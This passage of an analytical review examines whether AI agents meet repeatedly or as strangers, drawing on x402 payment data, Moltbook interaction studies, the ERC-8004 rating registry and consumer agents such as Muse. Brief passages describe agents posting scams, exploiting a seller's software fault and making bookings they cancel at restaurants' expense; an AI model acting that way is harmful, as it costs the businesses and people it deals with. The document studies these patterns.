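| Unattributed | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made nearly all the self-payments, sending 27.1 million of them in about two weeks of November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. The largest internal cluster operates under the name lnpay. Its 337 paying wallets sent 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98% of the money it received to the wallet that had funded the paying wallets.

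People have a reason to do this because public websites rank services by how many payments they complete. Each extra payment costs the operator almost nothing, since facilitators cover the transaction fee. The daily payment count fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment in January 2026.

The internal group is the least certain of the three. A company that manages wallets for many customers might also fund them all from one account, and its transfers could reflect real demand. Ling and colleagues therefore don't claim that each cluster has a single owner. If every cluster flagged by only one kind of evidence turned out to be independent, the fictitious and internal payments together would fall from 85% of the total to 72%. About 99 million payments would still provide no evidence of whether two independent parties met again.

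### Wallets that pay on one day only

On Base, 72.6% of all paying wallets were active on only one day. The share was 6.1% among wallets that paid services listed in a public catalogue and not tied to any operator. The shares were lowest, about 2%, among the wallets behind fictitious and internal payments, because their operators funded them once and then ran them for weeks or months.

The first figure mostly describes the 457,400 unattributed payers, who make up over nine-tenths of all the wallets. It is unclear how many of them were agents buying something. The number of active payers peaked at 175,234 in October 2025, when a project called PING let anyone create units of a new digital token by making x402 payments. Many single-day wallets may have belonged to people who only wanted the token.

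Ling and colleagues also had seven people judge a sample of 500 payers by their behaviour, and trained statistical models on those judgments. The models classed 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like artificial payers. This is weak evidence, as they admit, because people may mistake ordinary automated buying for fraud and the models would reproduce that mistake.

The 6.1% covers a much smaller group of wallets, but one more likely to be buying a service. The median wallet in it was active over 16 days. Of those that lasted more than a week, 59% lasted more than four weeks. The 6.1% is uncertain, though, because Ling and colleagues don't say whether the single-day shares exclude wallets with fewer than 50 payments, as their comparison of the same groups' daily rhythms does. If so, the 6.1% leaves out most of the wallets that tried a service once and left.

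The number of days a wallet is active is also a poor measure of whether its encounters are one-shot. A wallet active for a single afternoon can pay the same seller 500 times, and on all but the last of those payments the seller risks losing the next one if it cheats. Another wallet can stay active for six months without using the same seller twice.

The census of a second blockchain, Solana, gives more direct evidence about counterparts. It found that 95.4% of 227,133 payers sent at least nine-tenths of their payments to a single recipient. Both loyal customers and wallets that paid only once would fit this pattern. A single funder had supplied the first money for 56.6% of the payers, and one recipient took 64.5% of all payments. Much of the apparent loyalty is therefore probably one operation's wallets making the payments their operator set them up to make.

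Payments on Base also went almost entirely one way, with only about 2.5% of the links between a payer and a recipient including a payment in the other direction. Ling and colleagues present this as one of several signs that the network is a set of separate stars, each with an operator at the centre, rather than a market in which agents trade with many others. They add that an honest business billing its customers would also produce one-way links. A household can pay its electricity company every month for decades without receiving a payment, so one-way payment is weak evidence of how often two parties meet.

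### How an average of 190 can mislead

The 136.7 million payments on Base ran along 718,668 links, each joining one payer to one recipient, for an average of 190 payments per link. That average implies that 99.5% of payments were followed by another along the same link, compared with 18% of sales on eBay in 1999. Taken at face value, a 99.5% chance of another payment would make honesty worthwhile in almost any deal.

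But the three self-paying wallets, the 337 wallets of lnpay and four very busy wallets in a cluster called ainalyst account for 67.5 million payments. Those payments went over roughly 344 links, or one link in 2,000, with an average of almost 200,000 payments each. Without those links, the average drops by half, to 96 payments per link. That figure still includes other clusters, such as t54, which made 29.5 million payments, of which less than 1% left the cluster.

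Even without artificial payments, the average would be typical of few payer-recipient pairs, because one very active pair can raise it. In June 2026, one payer began paying one recipient so often that the daily number of payments on Base rose by about 395,000.

Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days ending in early August 2026, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They report an average of 689 payments per buyer and 138 per seller, and conclude that the market centres on repeated exchange of small services. The averages can't support this conclusion because they don't show how each buyer divided its payments among sellers. They would be the same whether buyers spread their payments evenly, each paying any given seller far less than once a month, or made almost all of them to one regular seller. Jin and colleagues also did not separate out payments within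 clusters, and their total of 388,000 payments a day is slightly smaller than the jump that one pair had caused a few weeks earlier.

The refilled wallets in Grigera Naón's article have the same weakness. A customer who refills a wallet every week does so because the purchases are useful, but in the ainalyst cluster the recipient sent money to a paying wallet and got it back 16 seconds later.

The averages hide a split between one-time and frequent payers, which also appears in ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*. ASPERN is a little-known data site that combines several payment systems, so its figures deserve less weight. It lists 39,843 addresses that had ever paid, of which 19,701 had paid only once. It also attributes 87% of all payments to just 446 addresses. About half the payers were one-time customers, but a payment picked at random would very probably come from one of those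 446 addresses. As on eBay, counting parties gives a different picture from counting encounters, and the gap here is larger.

Counting by value doesn't give a clearer answer. Over half of the value on Base was fictitious. Of the $12.8 million in unattributed payments, only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in the catalogue. The rest went to unidentified recipients, some of which may be private services. The $187,861 is the clearest evidence of independent buyers paying known sellers, but it is less than half a percent of the total value, which is too little to say how agents will spend larger sums.

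### What a wallet leaves out

These figures describe wallets, and one operator can create any number of wallets. Wallet counts can therefore make the group of customers look broader than it is. On Base, the 112 busiest paying wallets made half of all payments, but when Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets by operator, three operators accounted for half.

Several agents can also share a wallet, so a seller that recognises a returning wallet may be dealing with a different agent. Jin and colleagues sampled 746 agent identities from public registries and found 605 different wallets behind them. The owner of an identity may use one wallet to hold it and another to act for the agent.

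A wallet address also doesn't show whether an AI agent controls the wallet. A simple script, or a person with the right software, can sign an x402 payment too. ASPERN could match only 584 of its 39,843 paying addresses, about 1.5%, to a named agent. Purchases that an agent makes through its owner's shop account or bank card don't appear on a blockchain.

The timing of payments hints at who makes the decisions. The wallets in clusters paid at nearly the same rate all day and night, while wallets that paid catalogued services had strong daily peaks and lulls, as people do. The daily pattern is consistent with a person starting a task during working hours and an agent making the purchases. If so, the lasting player is the person, who may come back the next day with a new copy of the agent or a new wallet.

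The first test of a one-shot strategic encounter is whether at least one party would gain by defecting. At least a fifth of the payments on Base, and possibly most of them, fail this test because a wallet is paying itself or another wallet with the same owner, so there is no one else to cheat.

Payments to independent sellers can pass this test. *A402* points out that facilitators submit payments without checking that the seller has done the work, so a seller could take the money and send nothing, as in the trust game. But the buyer's risk is usually small. The average payment in Jin and colleagues' data was 5.5 cents, and a buyer that gets nothing for the first request can decline to make a second. Someone who needs a thousand records can also buy them one at a time, as Raihani and Bshary's traders do.

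The seller can also lose. Jin and colleagues collected bug reports from software projects for agents, and one report described a program that kept finished work available even though payment had failed. A buyer's agent could learn to exploit such a fault.

Many sellers have little future business to protect. Ling and colleagues matched 25,163 catalogue entries on Base to 811 recipients, of which 624 had ever received a payment. The median recipient in that group had earned $3.96 in total.

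The blockchain records that money moved but not whether the buyer received anything, so it doesn't show how often sellers cheat. If two independent parties traded a thousand times, they were probably satisfied with each other. If a wallet paid once, its owner may have been cheated, may have needed nothing more, or may have opened another wallet.

### Who answers whom on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and comments and people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents use OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. Agents rarely exchange money there, but each account has a name and a public history, so the site shows whether agents with persistent identities interact with each other again.

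In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. To measure reciprocity, they drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first had commented on something the second wrote. Of the 1,151,825 links, 3.3% were reciprocated, meaning the second agent had also commented on something the first wrote.

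The percentage counts each mutual pair twice, once for each direction. The 18,855 mutual pairs made up about 1.7% of all pairs that had any contact.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that the author never returned to 474,644 of the 519,297 threads that had at least one comment, or 91.4%. They describe this as the share of authors who never return to their own threads, but an agent with a thousand abandoned threads counts a thousand times. The share of agents that never answered a comment could therefore be quite different. On Reddit, by their account, authors take part in roughly 30–40% of their threads.

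The study compares Moltbook's reciprocity with 30–60% for human online communities and 22% for Twitter. The Twitter figure counts mutual follows. A follow takes one click and lasts until someone undoes it, so it isn't a fair comparison with comments. But the gap between Moltbook and human forums is large enough to remain despite some differences in method.

Agents can meet repeatedly even when reciprocity is low, because one agent can comment on another's posts every day without getting an answer. The 6.7 million comments average nearly six per link, but Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 58,747 monologues, in which one agent left at least five comments in another's thread. The most active account that lasted until the end of the study made 58,995 posts and comments, half of them within 0.012 seconds of the previous one. As with payments, a few busy accounts raise the average.

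Most agents didn't stay long enough to build a relationship. Among agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when the data ended.

*MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, suggests more structure than this. It describes dense local groups inside a network that connects nearly everyone. The best-connected 1% of agents held between 46% and 65% of the positions that link other agents, depending on how the paper defines the network. An ordinary agent may therefore meet the same few prolific accounts repeatedly, even if it never meets most other ordinary agents twice.

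### Why reciprocity fell from 20% to 3%

Earlier studies of Moltbook found higher reciprocity. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 19.7% of links were mutual over the first three and a half days. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported 12.9% a few days later. The last column of the table comes from multiplying out their percentages.

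| Study | Data up to | Links | Share reciprocated | Mutual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 70,145 | 19.7% | about 6,900 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 February | 209,504 | 12.9% | about 13,500 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,151,825 | 3.3% | 18,855 |

The number of mutual pairs rose with each study and nearly tripled between the first and the last, but the number of links grew sixteenfold. If the three samples are comparable, only about 2% of the links that formed after 31 January were reciprocated, even though a longer study should raise reciprocity by giving agents more time to answer.

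Growth in the number of agents explains part of the fall in reciprocity. Holtz found that the median agent had replied to only one other, while a few accounts had replied to a very large number. When thousands of newcomers arrive, these accounts can reply to each of them within minutes. Reciprocity then falls unless enough of the newcomers reply back, and most soon stopped posting.

On 5 February, Moltbook's operators told agents to visit every half hour instead of every few hours. Posts then increased faster than comments, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. Three days later, the operators limited new agents to 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average new agent's first-day actions fell from 33 to 4, but it wrote almost as many posts as before, so the limit mainly removed the comments that could have created mutual links.

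Some of the gap comes from how the researchers gathered the data. Li and colleagues included only posts in English. Zerhoudi and colleagues could retrieve only some of the replies to comments, although they later collected complete copies of 7,243 busy threads. Post authors usually respond to commenters in such replies, so the true reciprocity and share of authors who return are probably somewhat higher than reported. But this seems unlikely to account for most of a drop from 20% to 3%.

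Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, tested the scarcity of two-way contact without comparing samples. They took the network as it stood on 2 February and repeatedly rewired its links at random, keeping the number of links to and from each agent the same. Groups of three agents with mutual links were rarer in the real network than in the random ones. The fact that a few accounts do most of the commenting therefore doesn't fully explain why two-way contact is scarce.

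### Accounts, owners and stakes

A Moltbook account identifies a single agent more reliably than a wallet does, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. To register an agent, a person must vouch for it by email and with a post on the social network X. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight of them to exactly one agent. They conclude that no large groups of agents were under common control.

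This doesn't follow, because one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked X accounts, 98.8% had no profile picture of their own, and the median account had no followers. Such accounts could belong to people who rarely use X or to someone who opened hundreds to register agents, so we can't tell how many separate principals were on the site.

A post may not come from an agent either. Holtz could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents, and Li and colleagues cite reports that people were behind some of it. The number of accounts is also a bad measure of the population. Moltbook claimed over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 that had posted by 9 March.

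In nearly all of these encounters, too little is at stake to create a dilemma. An agent that ignores a comment saves a little computing time, and the commenter loses only a reply it could not have counted on. Moltbook therefore provides evidence about whether agents meet again, but not about whether they cooperate when they could gain by cheating.

The exceptions are posts that ask for money. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a classifier on human labels, and it put 48% of the posts and comments about economic matters in its most harmful category, which includes scams. Holtz found 1,521 identical copies of one message offering to help other agents make money. A sender who makes the same offer to that many strangers doesn't need to deal with any of them again.

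### Instructions and memory

The platform may have produced these patterns, so they may not reflect a fixed trait of AI agents. Agents on OpenClaw fetched a checklist from Moltbook at each visit and worked through it. For the first five weeks, the checklist had no step telling them to look for replies to their own posts, which probably helps explain why they didn't.

Zerhoudi and colleagues could test this explanation because, around 1 March, the operators rewrote the checklist to make answering activity on one's own posts the top priority. Post authors took part in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after it. The same revision told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, so agents were apparently following at least part of the new text.

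The test had only four days of data after the change, and Zerhoudi and colleagues think the new priority may have needed longer to take effect. They are inconsistent about what causes authors' absence. In one place they list it among the habits that come from the underlying model and persist regardless of instructions, and in another among those that a better checklist could fix.

Forgetting is the other possible explanation. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, and an agent that has forgotten a conversation has no reason to return to it. But this can't have been true of all of them. Li and colleagues quote one that would "check my own diary to find out who I am", and many others discussed how to store memories in files. A diary about oneself is not a record of other agents, but Moltbook kept a public history of what each account had written,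 which an agent could have consulted before replying.

Agents' instructions probably explain a good part of the pattern, because they can determine how often an agent meets the same counterpart before trust becomes relevant. An agent told to use last month's supplier will play a repeated game even if it remembers nothing, while the same model told to find the lowest price may deal with a stranger every time. The figures are therefore poor evidence that agents can't keep up a relationship. They are better evidence that agents don't start one unprompted, at least when nothing depends on it.

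## Whether agents can look up a stranger's record

Moltbook keeps a public history of what each account wrote, but it doesn't record whether the owner's agent honours its bargains. ERC-8004 is a public registry that could hold such a record. It gives each agent an identity, others can rate the agent, and a buyer's agent can read the ratings before paying a seller it has never met. The registry opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. If the ratings are informative, encounters between strangers who use the registry fail the third test of a one-shot encounter, which is that no record of it reaches later counterparts.

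### Registration, ratings and validation

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries, for identities, ratings and checks of finished work. Each is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

An owner registers an agent by having the identity contract issue a numbered token. The owner can link the token to a file describing what the agent does and where to reach it, either at registration or later. The owner can also sell the token, and because ratings attach to its number, the buyer gets the agent's record too.

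After a job, a client can send the ratings contract a number, up to two tags naming what the number measures, and a link to further details such as proof of payment. The contract rejects ratings only from the agent's own owner and operators, so any other wallet can rate the agent, even if the two have never dealt with each other. Clients can withdraw a rating, which marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the seller gave a refund.

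An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification was stricter. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and an agent had to sign a permission before a client could rate it. This would have stopped rivals from rating an agent they had never hired, but an owner could still have given permission to their own spare wallets.

In the third step, validation, a seller asks an outside checker to examine a piece of work. The checker might redo the job with its own money at stake, verify a mathematical proof, or rely on secure hardware that certifies what it ran. It then posts a result between 0 and 100. Reputation restrained List's ticket dealers only once a grading company could check quality, and validation could play the same role for agents. But in April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation contract only on test networks, where no real money changes hands.

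### What the registry held in May 2026

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. In the table, Sybil identities are identities that one party secretly runs in large numbers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
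| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations, or 7%, had both a valid file and a declared service. Over half of the registrations on Ethereum had no file at all. Most files on BNB Smart Chain were valid, but about 49,000 registrations, nearly all of them on that chain, used the same stock description of a trading agent. Readable files were scarce from the first day. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that 394 owners had registered the first 10,000 agents in under eight hours. Liu could retrieve readable files for 72 of them.

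People can legitimately reserve a number for later use or register agents for others. One platform's account on Base, for example, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. So although registration counts are a very poor measure of the number of working agents, they are not evidence of fraud.

About four-fifths of the registered agents had no ratings. On Ethereum the share was 95%. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that it was still 95% in June and that agents rarely rated other agents.

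It is often unclear what existing ratings measure. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an agent rated 100 for "privacy", with a comment that is a general remark about audited software and doesn't mention a job. Some reviewers on Base used the rating field to record revenue in dollars, so an agent with 100 for quality and 1,600 for revenue would have an average score of 850. Reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "reachable" both for a yes-or-no answer and for a score out of 100. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on one blockchain had no detectable relation to scores on the other.

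A client may have paid without attaching a receipt. To test this, Xiong and colleagues checked whether each Base reviewer had made a payment to anyone in the form that x402 uses, and only 6.2% had. The others may have used a free service, paid in some other way, or paid from a different wallet, but a later buyer cannot tell.

### How the Sybil flag works and how it can err

Someone usually has to send a new wallet some of the blockchain's own currency so that it can pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put all three in one group. They also merged groups on different blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on both. They flagged reviewers who shared a funder in this way, but ignored funding that came from smart contracts.

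If two strangers withdraw money from the same exchange, the exchange's wallet may be the first to fund each of their wallets, which would make them look like one person. Ling and colleagues excluded exchanges for this reason when they grouped payment wallets, but Xiong and colleagues describe no such exclusion. A platform that sets up a funded wallet for each customer would also make its customers look like one person.

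The flag can also miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The funding rule does not flag this group, although the reviews probably don't come from 80 separate customers.

The largest flagged groups behave in ways that support the flag. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, almost three-quarters of the blockchain's total, including 6,295 in one 24-hour period. They are very unlikely to be 20 independent clients. But they may not be trying to inflate scores, because their usual score was 70. Among agents on BNB Smart Chain that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 9 points, which suggests an automated testing service at least as much as a fraud. On Ethereum, however, flagged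 ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points, and by 16 for agents with a valid file and a declared service. Buyers are most likely to consider those agents, so deliberate inflation is a more plausible explanation there.

The 770 ratings on Base that cite a payment are harder to interpret. The flag caught 93% of them, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a cited payment doesn't indicate whether a rating is genuine, since nobody verifies the citation. Yet they also traced 668 of these ratings to actual payments into a single escrow service, and the flag must have caught at least 611 of those 668. Either the flag caught real customers who got their wallets from the same source, or operators were hiring their own agents. The payment data can't distinguish between these explanations, because deposits into the escrow don't identify the agent that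 will receive the money.

The flagged share is therefore better read as the share of reviewers who may not be independent than as the share of fakes. The difference matters little to a buyer deciding whether to trust a stranger.

### How one rating moves an average

Suppose an agent has four ratings that average 80, and its owner wants an average of 90. The contract doesn't cap ratings at 100, so adding a single rating of 130 is enough. With a cap, the owner would need to add four ratings of 100. On Base, where the median cost of writing a rating is $0.0027, those four would cost about one cent.

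Lowering a score works the same way. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. A program that reads only the average would not detect that rating, though a person would notice it.

Most agents have so few ratings that someone can raise their average without using extreme values. For the median agent on each of the three blockchains, one extra rating of 100 was enough to raise the average to 90.

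Xiong and colleagues found that the median Base agent with at least one traceable payment had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of a rating. This figure misses money that arrived through escrow or shared wallets. It also measures an agent's total income, not its potential gain from cheating one client. But even the average x402 payment in Jin and colleagues' data, 5.5 cents, is 20 times the cost of a rating.

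The score therefore does not deter cheating. An agent that cheats can register again under a new name and buy a rating of 100, which gives it a perfect average and spares it most of the worse treatment newcomers would otherwise get. A competitor can also ruin an honest agent's score for the same fraction of a cent, so agents have less reason to protect a good record.

### Choosing whose ratings to count

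The designers intended the registry to make ratings public in a common format, and never presented the plain average as a measure of trustworthiness. They warned in Ethereum's specification that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks, and they expected outside services to rate the reviewers and do the scoring. In the deployed version, a program requesting an average from the contract must list the reviewers to include.

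A buyer can defend itself well against fake reviews by counting only ratings from reviewers it already trusts. If a firm counts only ratings from its own agents and two auditors it knows, a thousand fake reviewers can't affect the result. This helps much less when the reviewers are strangers too, which is the usual situation in an open market. A service called Helixa already calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but buyers then have to trust Helixa, and only its users benefit.

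Filtering also reduces privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* explains that anyone can now list all the ratings a client has given an agent and infer how the client trades. A firm that rates its suppliers honestly under a recognisable address would reveal those suppliers to its competitors. The paper proposes letting reviewers prove that they qualify without revealing who they are.

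The registry was also less than four months old when Xiong and colleagues' data ended, and eBay's ratings had flaws for years before the site corrected some of them. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money. Participants in the discussion of OB-David's study pointed out that much of what agents do leaves no trace on a blockchain. A shortage of ratings may therefore partly reflect unrecorded business.

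### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales for each tag, a standard test of whether an agent is live, and a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average. They also suggest limiting how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Using a median prevents the single-rating attack, but an attacker could still bring the median of the agent with 1,552 ratings down to zero by adding 1,553 ratings, at a total cost of about $4 on Base. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed add-on, also relies on volume. It halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives the score full weight only at 1,024 ratings. An honest agent might need years to earn that many, but faking them would cost less than $3.

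A limit per wallet is just as weak by itself, since anyone can open more wallets. Xiong and colleagues therefore want a limit per principal, which they would identify from shared funding or a verified identity. Any error in the Sybil flag would then affect the scores. In the official discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer reports that when a regulated custodian holds a firm's keys, the custodian's key signs the firm's ratings. A limit per key would also treat all of the custodian's customers as one reviewer.

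Their most useful proposal is probably to require a verified payment behind each rating. This would exclude reviewers who have never bought anything, but not owners who hire their own agents and get the money back, as many wallets on Base seem to do. Faking a rating would cost these owners only the payment service's fee. If an escrow service charged 5%, an owner could fake $100 of business for $5. That would deter someone planning to steal $3 but not $500, so a buyer would need to compare the paid business behind a record with the size of the next deal.

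Some developers already write ratings this way. Elsewhere in the *ERC-8004* discussion, the builders of Assay Protocol describe an escrow contract on Base that posts an agent's score after every successful settlement. If it posts nothing after a failure, a buyer doesn't learn of the failure until the agent completes another job and Assay posts a lower score.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where agents submit ratings backed by evidence. Cairn gives old ratings less weight and adjusts scores for the amount of evidence behind them, so one perfect rating doesn't produce a perfect score. Chard tested it in simulations against reviewers who lied, colluded or disguised themselves, and also used it to rate agents in production.

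Xiong and colleagues' last main proposal is to attach a stake to each rating, which the reviewer would lose if someone successfully disputed the rating. This makes lying expensive if someone can decide disputes correctly. But it also asks honest clients to risk money to help strangers, when only about half of eBay's buyers left a rating even though it was free. A stake large enough to discourage fake ratings could easily discourage more of the honest ones.

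### Measurements after May 2026

The registry later grew much larger but kept many of the same weaknesses. ASPERN's *rating changes* reports that at the end of November 2026 it had 2,358,039 registrations across a wider set of blockchains and 911,582 ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of the ratings. Of 236,802 rated agents, 92% had exactly one reviewer, so using a median and setting a limit per reviewer would change little for them. ASPERN also tried to contact 2,088 computers that host registered agents, and 279 answered successfully.

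ASPERN's totals are less reliable than Xiong and colleagues' and can't show how fast the registry grew. In October, its page *independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital* listed 941,317 registrations, but ASPERN has since changed the label on that count.

The standard itself shows less sign of change. In July, 0G Labs (2026) still described ERC-8004 as a draft, and its new deployment included the identity and ratings contracts but not validation. Developers have connected validation services on test networks. One, described in the discussion of *ERC-8004*, gives anyone at least 24 hours to challenge a result, which may suit a large computing job but not a five-cent request for data.

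### When a stranger has a usable record

Once the flagged ratings are removed, about 6,000 of the 173,473 agents in the May data (3.5%) still have a rating. Most of the remaining ratings also lack evidence of a deal. The 3.5% is a share of agents, not encounters, so a few busy sellers with better records could account for a larger share of purchases. Still, an agent that picks an unfamiliar counterpart from the registry should assume that the counterpart has no informative record, whatever its score.

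For a record to deter cheating, the next buyer also has to see it, but none of the studies of ERC-8004 measured how many buying agents read the ratings before they pay. If few do, better ratings alone would not make cheating unprofitable.

An encounter through ERC-8004 can therefore be one-shot in the third sense even though both agents have permanent numbers and public scores. It may still fail the fourth test if an escrow service holds the payment or the buyer can sue the firm that owns the seller. The registry's ratings are most likely to be meaningful within a group whose members already know which reviewers to trust, such as 30 companies that buy from the same suppliers. A supplier that cheated one of them could register again, but its new registration would have no ratings from the other 29, and it could not buy one of their ratings for $0.0027.

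## Agents that act for known people and firms

When an agent buys through its owner's existing account, the shop already has the owner's name, address and past orders, so the agent doesn't need a public registry to give it an identity. The best-known consumer agents work this way. Firms also use software to negotiate with suppliers or set prices against rivals, and they deal with these same companies for years.

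### Personal agents and whom they deal with

Dots are OpenAI's personal agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a request, depending on which accounts and services the user has opened to them. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them in December to those paying $20.

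Meta reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up an agent on Muse, its rival product, in the six weeks after 8 September (Osmonbekov 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Setting up an agent takes less commitment than using one, and The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports from internal data that just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week a few weeks after the launch.

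These purchases are thousands of times larger than the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents. If one in eleven of Muse's daily users made a single $200 purchase, their total spending would exceed the $44.1 million that Ling and colleagues counted on Base over 280 days. Personal agents probably already handle far more money than agents that pay by blockchain, although blockchain payments are easier for researchers to study.

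Neither company reports how often its agents deal with other agents, but the tasks they describe mostly involve websites and people. OpenAI measures Dots on jobs such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, according to Forlini. Meta (2026) says that Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate, for example to lower a bill or get more for a used car. A person who receives a call made through Muse may also be talking to a human contractor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, describes internal posts showing that contractors had placed some of these calls.

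For security, Meta runs each Muse on a separate virtual machine that other people's agents can't reach. Two agents can still meet through an ordinary channel. If one person's Muse advertises a car and another person's Muse answers the ad, the two may haggle by email without either owner knowing that both sides are software.

Direct contact between agents may soon become more common. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move away from agents that navigate every site as a human would. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how consumers' agents deal with companies' agents. Meta also sells agents to businesses. Telecompaper's *Meta to launch Enterprise Platform incorporating Muse AI and B2B messaging agent* describes a package that combines Meta's existing Business Agent with Muse. Meta could then supply both the buyer's and the seller's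 agents in a sale.

### Whether the shop and the customer meet again

The customer is usually the player who persists across these purchases, even though OpenAI now runs different Dots tasks on different models to save computing power. A grocer that fills an order from the same account every Friday has the same reason to send fresh vegetables as it did before the customer used an agent.

A $200 purchase from a shop the customer has never used may be a one-shot encounter. No one has published figures on how often Muse users return to the same seller, so the share of one-shot encounters is unknown. An agent could lower that share by remembering what its owner liked and reordering from the same shop, or raise it by comparing far more shops than a person would and choosing a new one every time to save a dollar.

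Some of Muse's features also make a customer harder to recognise. Muse can pay with a single-use card number, which protects the customer's real card but prevents a shop from using the number to link two orders. The shop would need an account, an email address or a delivery address to link them. This payment method also includes purchase protection for damaged or lost items and some returns, but that deters a bad seller only if the seller bears the cost.

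A shop may rarely see the same Muse user twice but still deal with Meta every day. Meta could stop sending customers to a shop that cheats a few of them, much as eBay can remove a seller. Osmonbekov notes that agents like Muse could give Meta more influence over which sellers people find. But Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, which would give it a reason to keep a busy seller that cheats. Meta has not said that it will keep a record of which shops cheat.

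Customers' agents can also misbehave, for example by reserving tables at three restaurants for the same evening and cancelling two at the last minute, which costs those two restaurants money. The booking platform Resy is among those that have told customers not to use automated agents on them, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. A restaurant that can recognise the customer can refuse their next booking, but if it can't tell that an agent made the reservation, it won't know whether to blame one careless person or software that millions of people use.

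### What a shop can learn about an agent

Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes the choice a company currently faces as all-or-nothing. The company can block agents altogether, or an agent can sign in as the customer and do everything the customer could. Companies then spend effort detecting agents, and agents spend effort avoiding detection.

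The standard that Osmonbekov mentions is the Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, announced in October 2026. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) describes how a visit works under the first draft. The customer's agent fetches a file from the company's website that lists the ways to connect. It can then act as a guest, for instance to check whether an item is in stock. If the task requires an account, the customer signs in and allows the agent either to read information only or to make changes as well. The company treats the visit as one session, even if the agent moves from the website to a chat with the company's own agent.

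A guest has no history, but has little opportunity to cheat when asking about stock. The draft requires an identity at about the point where one starts to matter. Customers can't yet set finer limits under the draft, such as permission to change an order but not to place a new one.

Payment companies have focused on the purchase itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. If the customer is present, the agent fills a basket and the customer signs a mandate for those items at that price. If the customer wants the agent to act later, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale, the customer signs a mandate in advance specifying what the agent may buy and under what conditions. The card network and the customer's bank receive another mandate showing that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

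Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, takes effect before anything is added to a basket. An approved agent cryptographically signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a published key. The agent can also indicate whether it is browsing or buying, and pass on details that let the shop recognise a returning customer.

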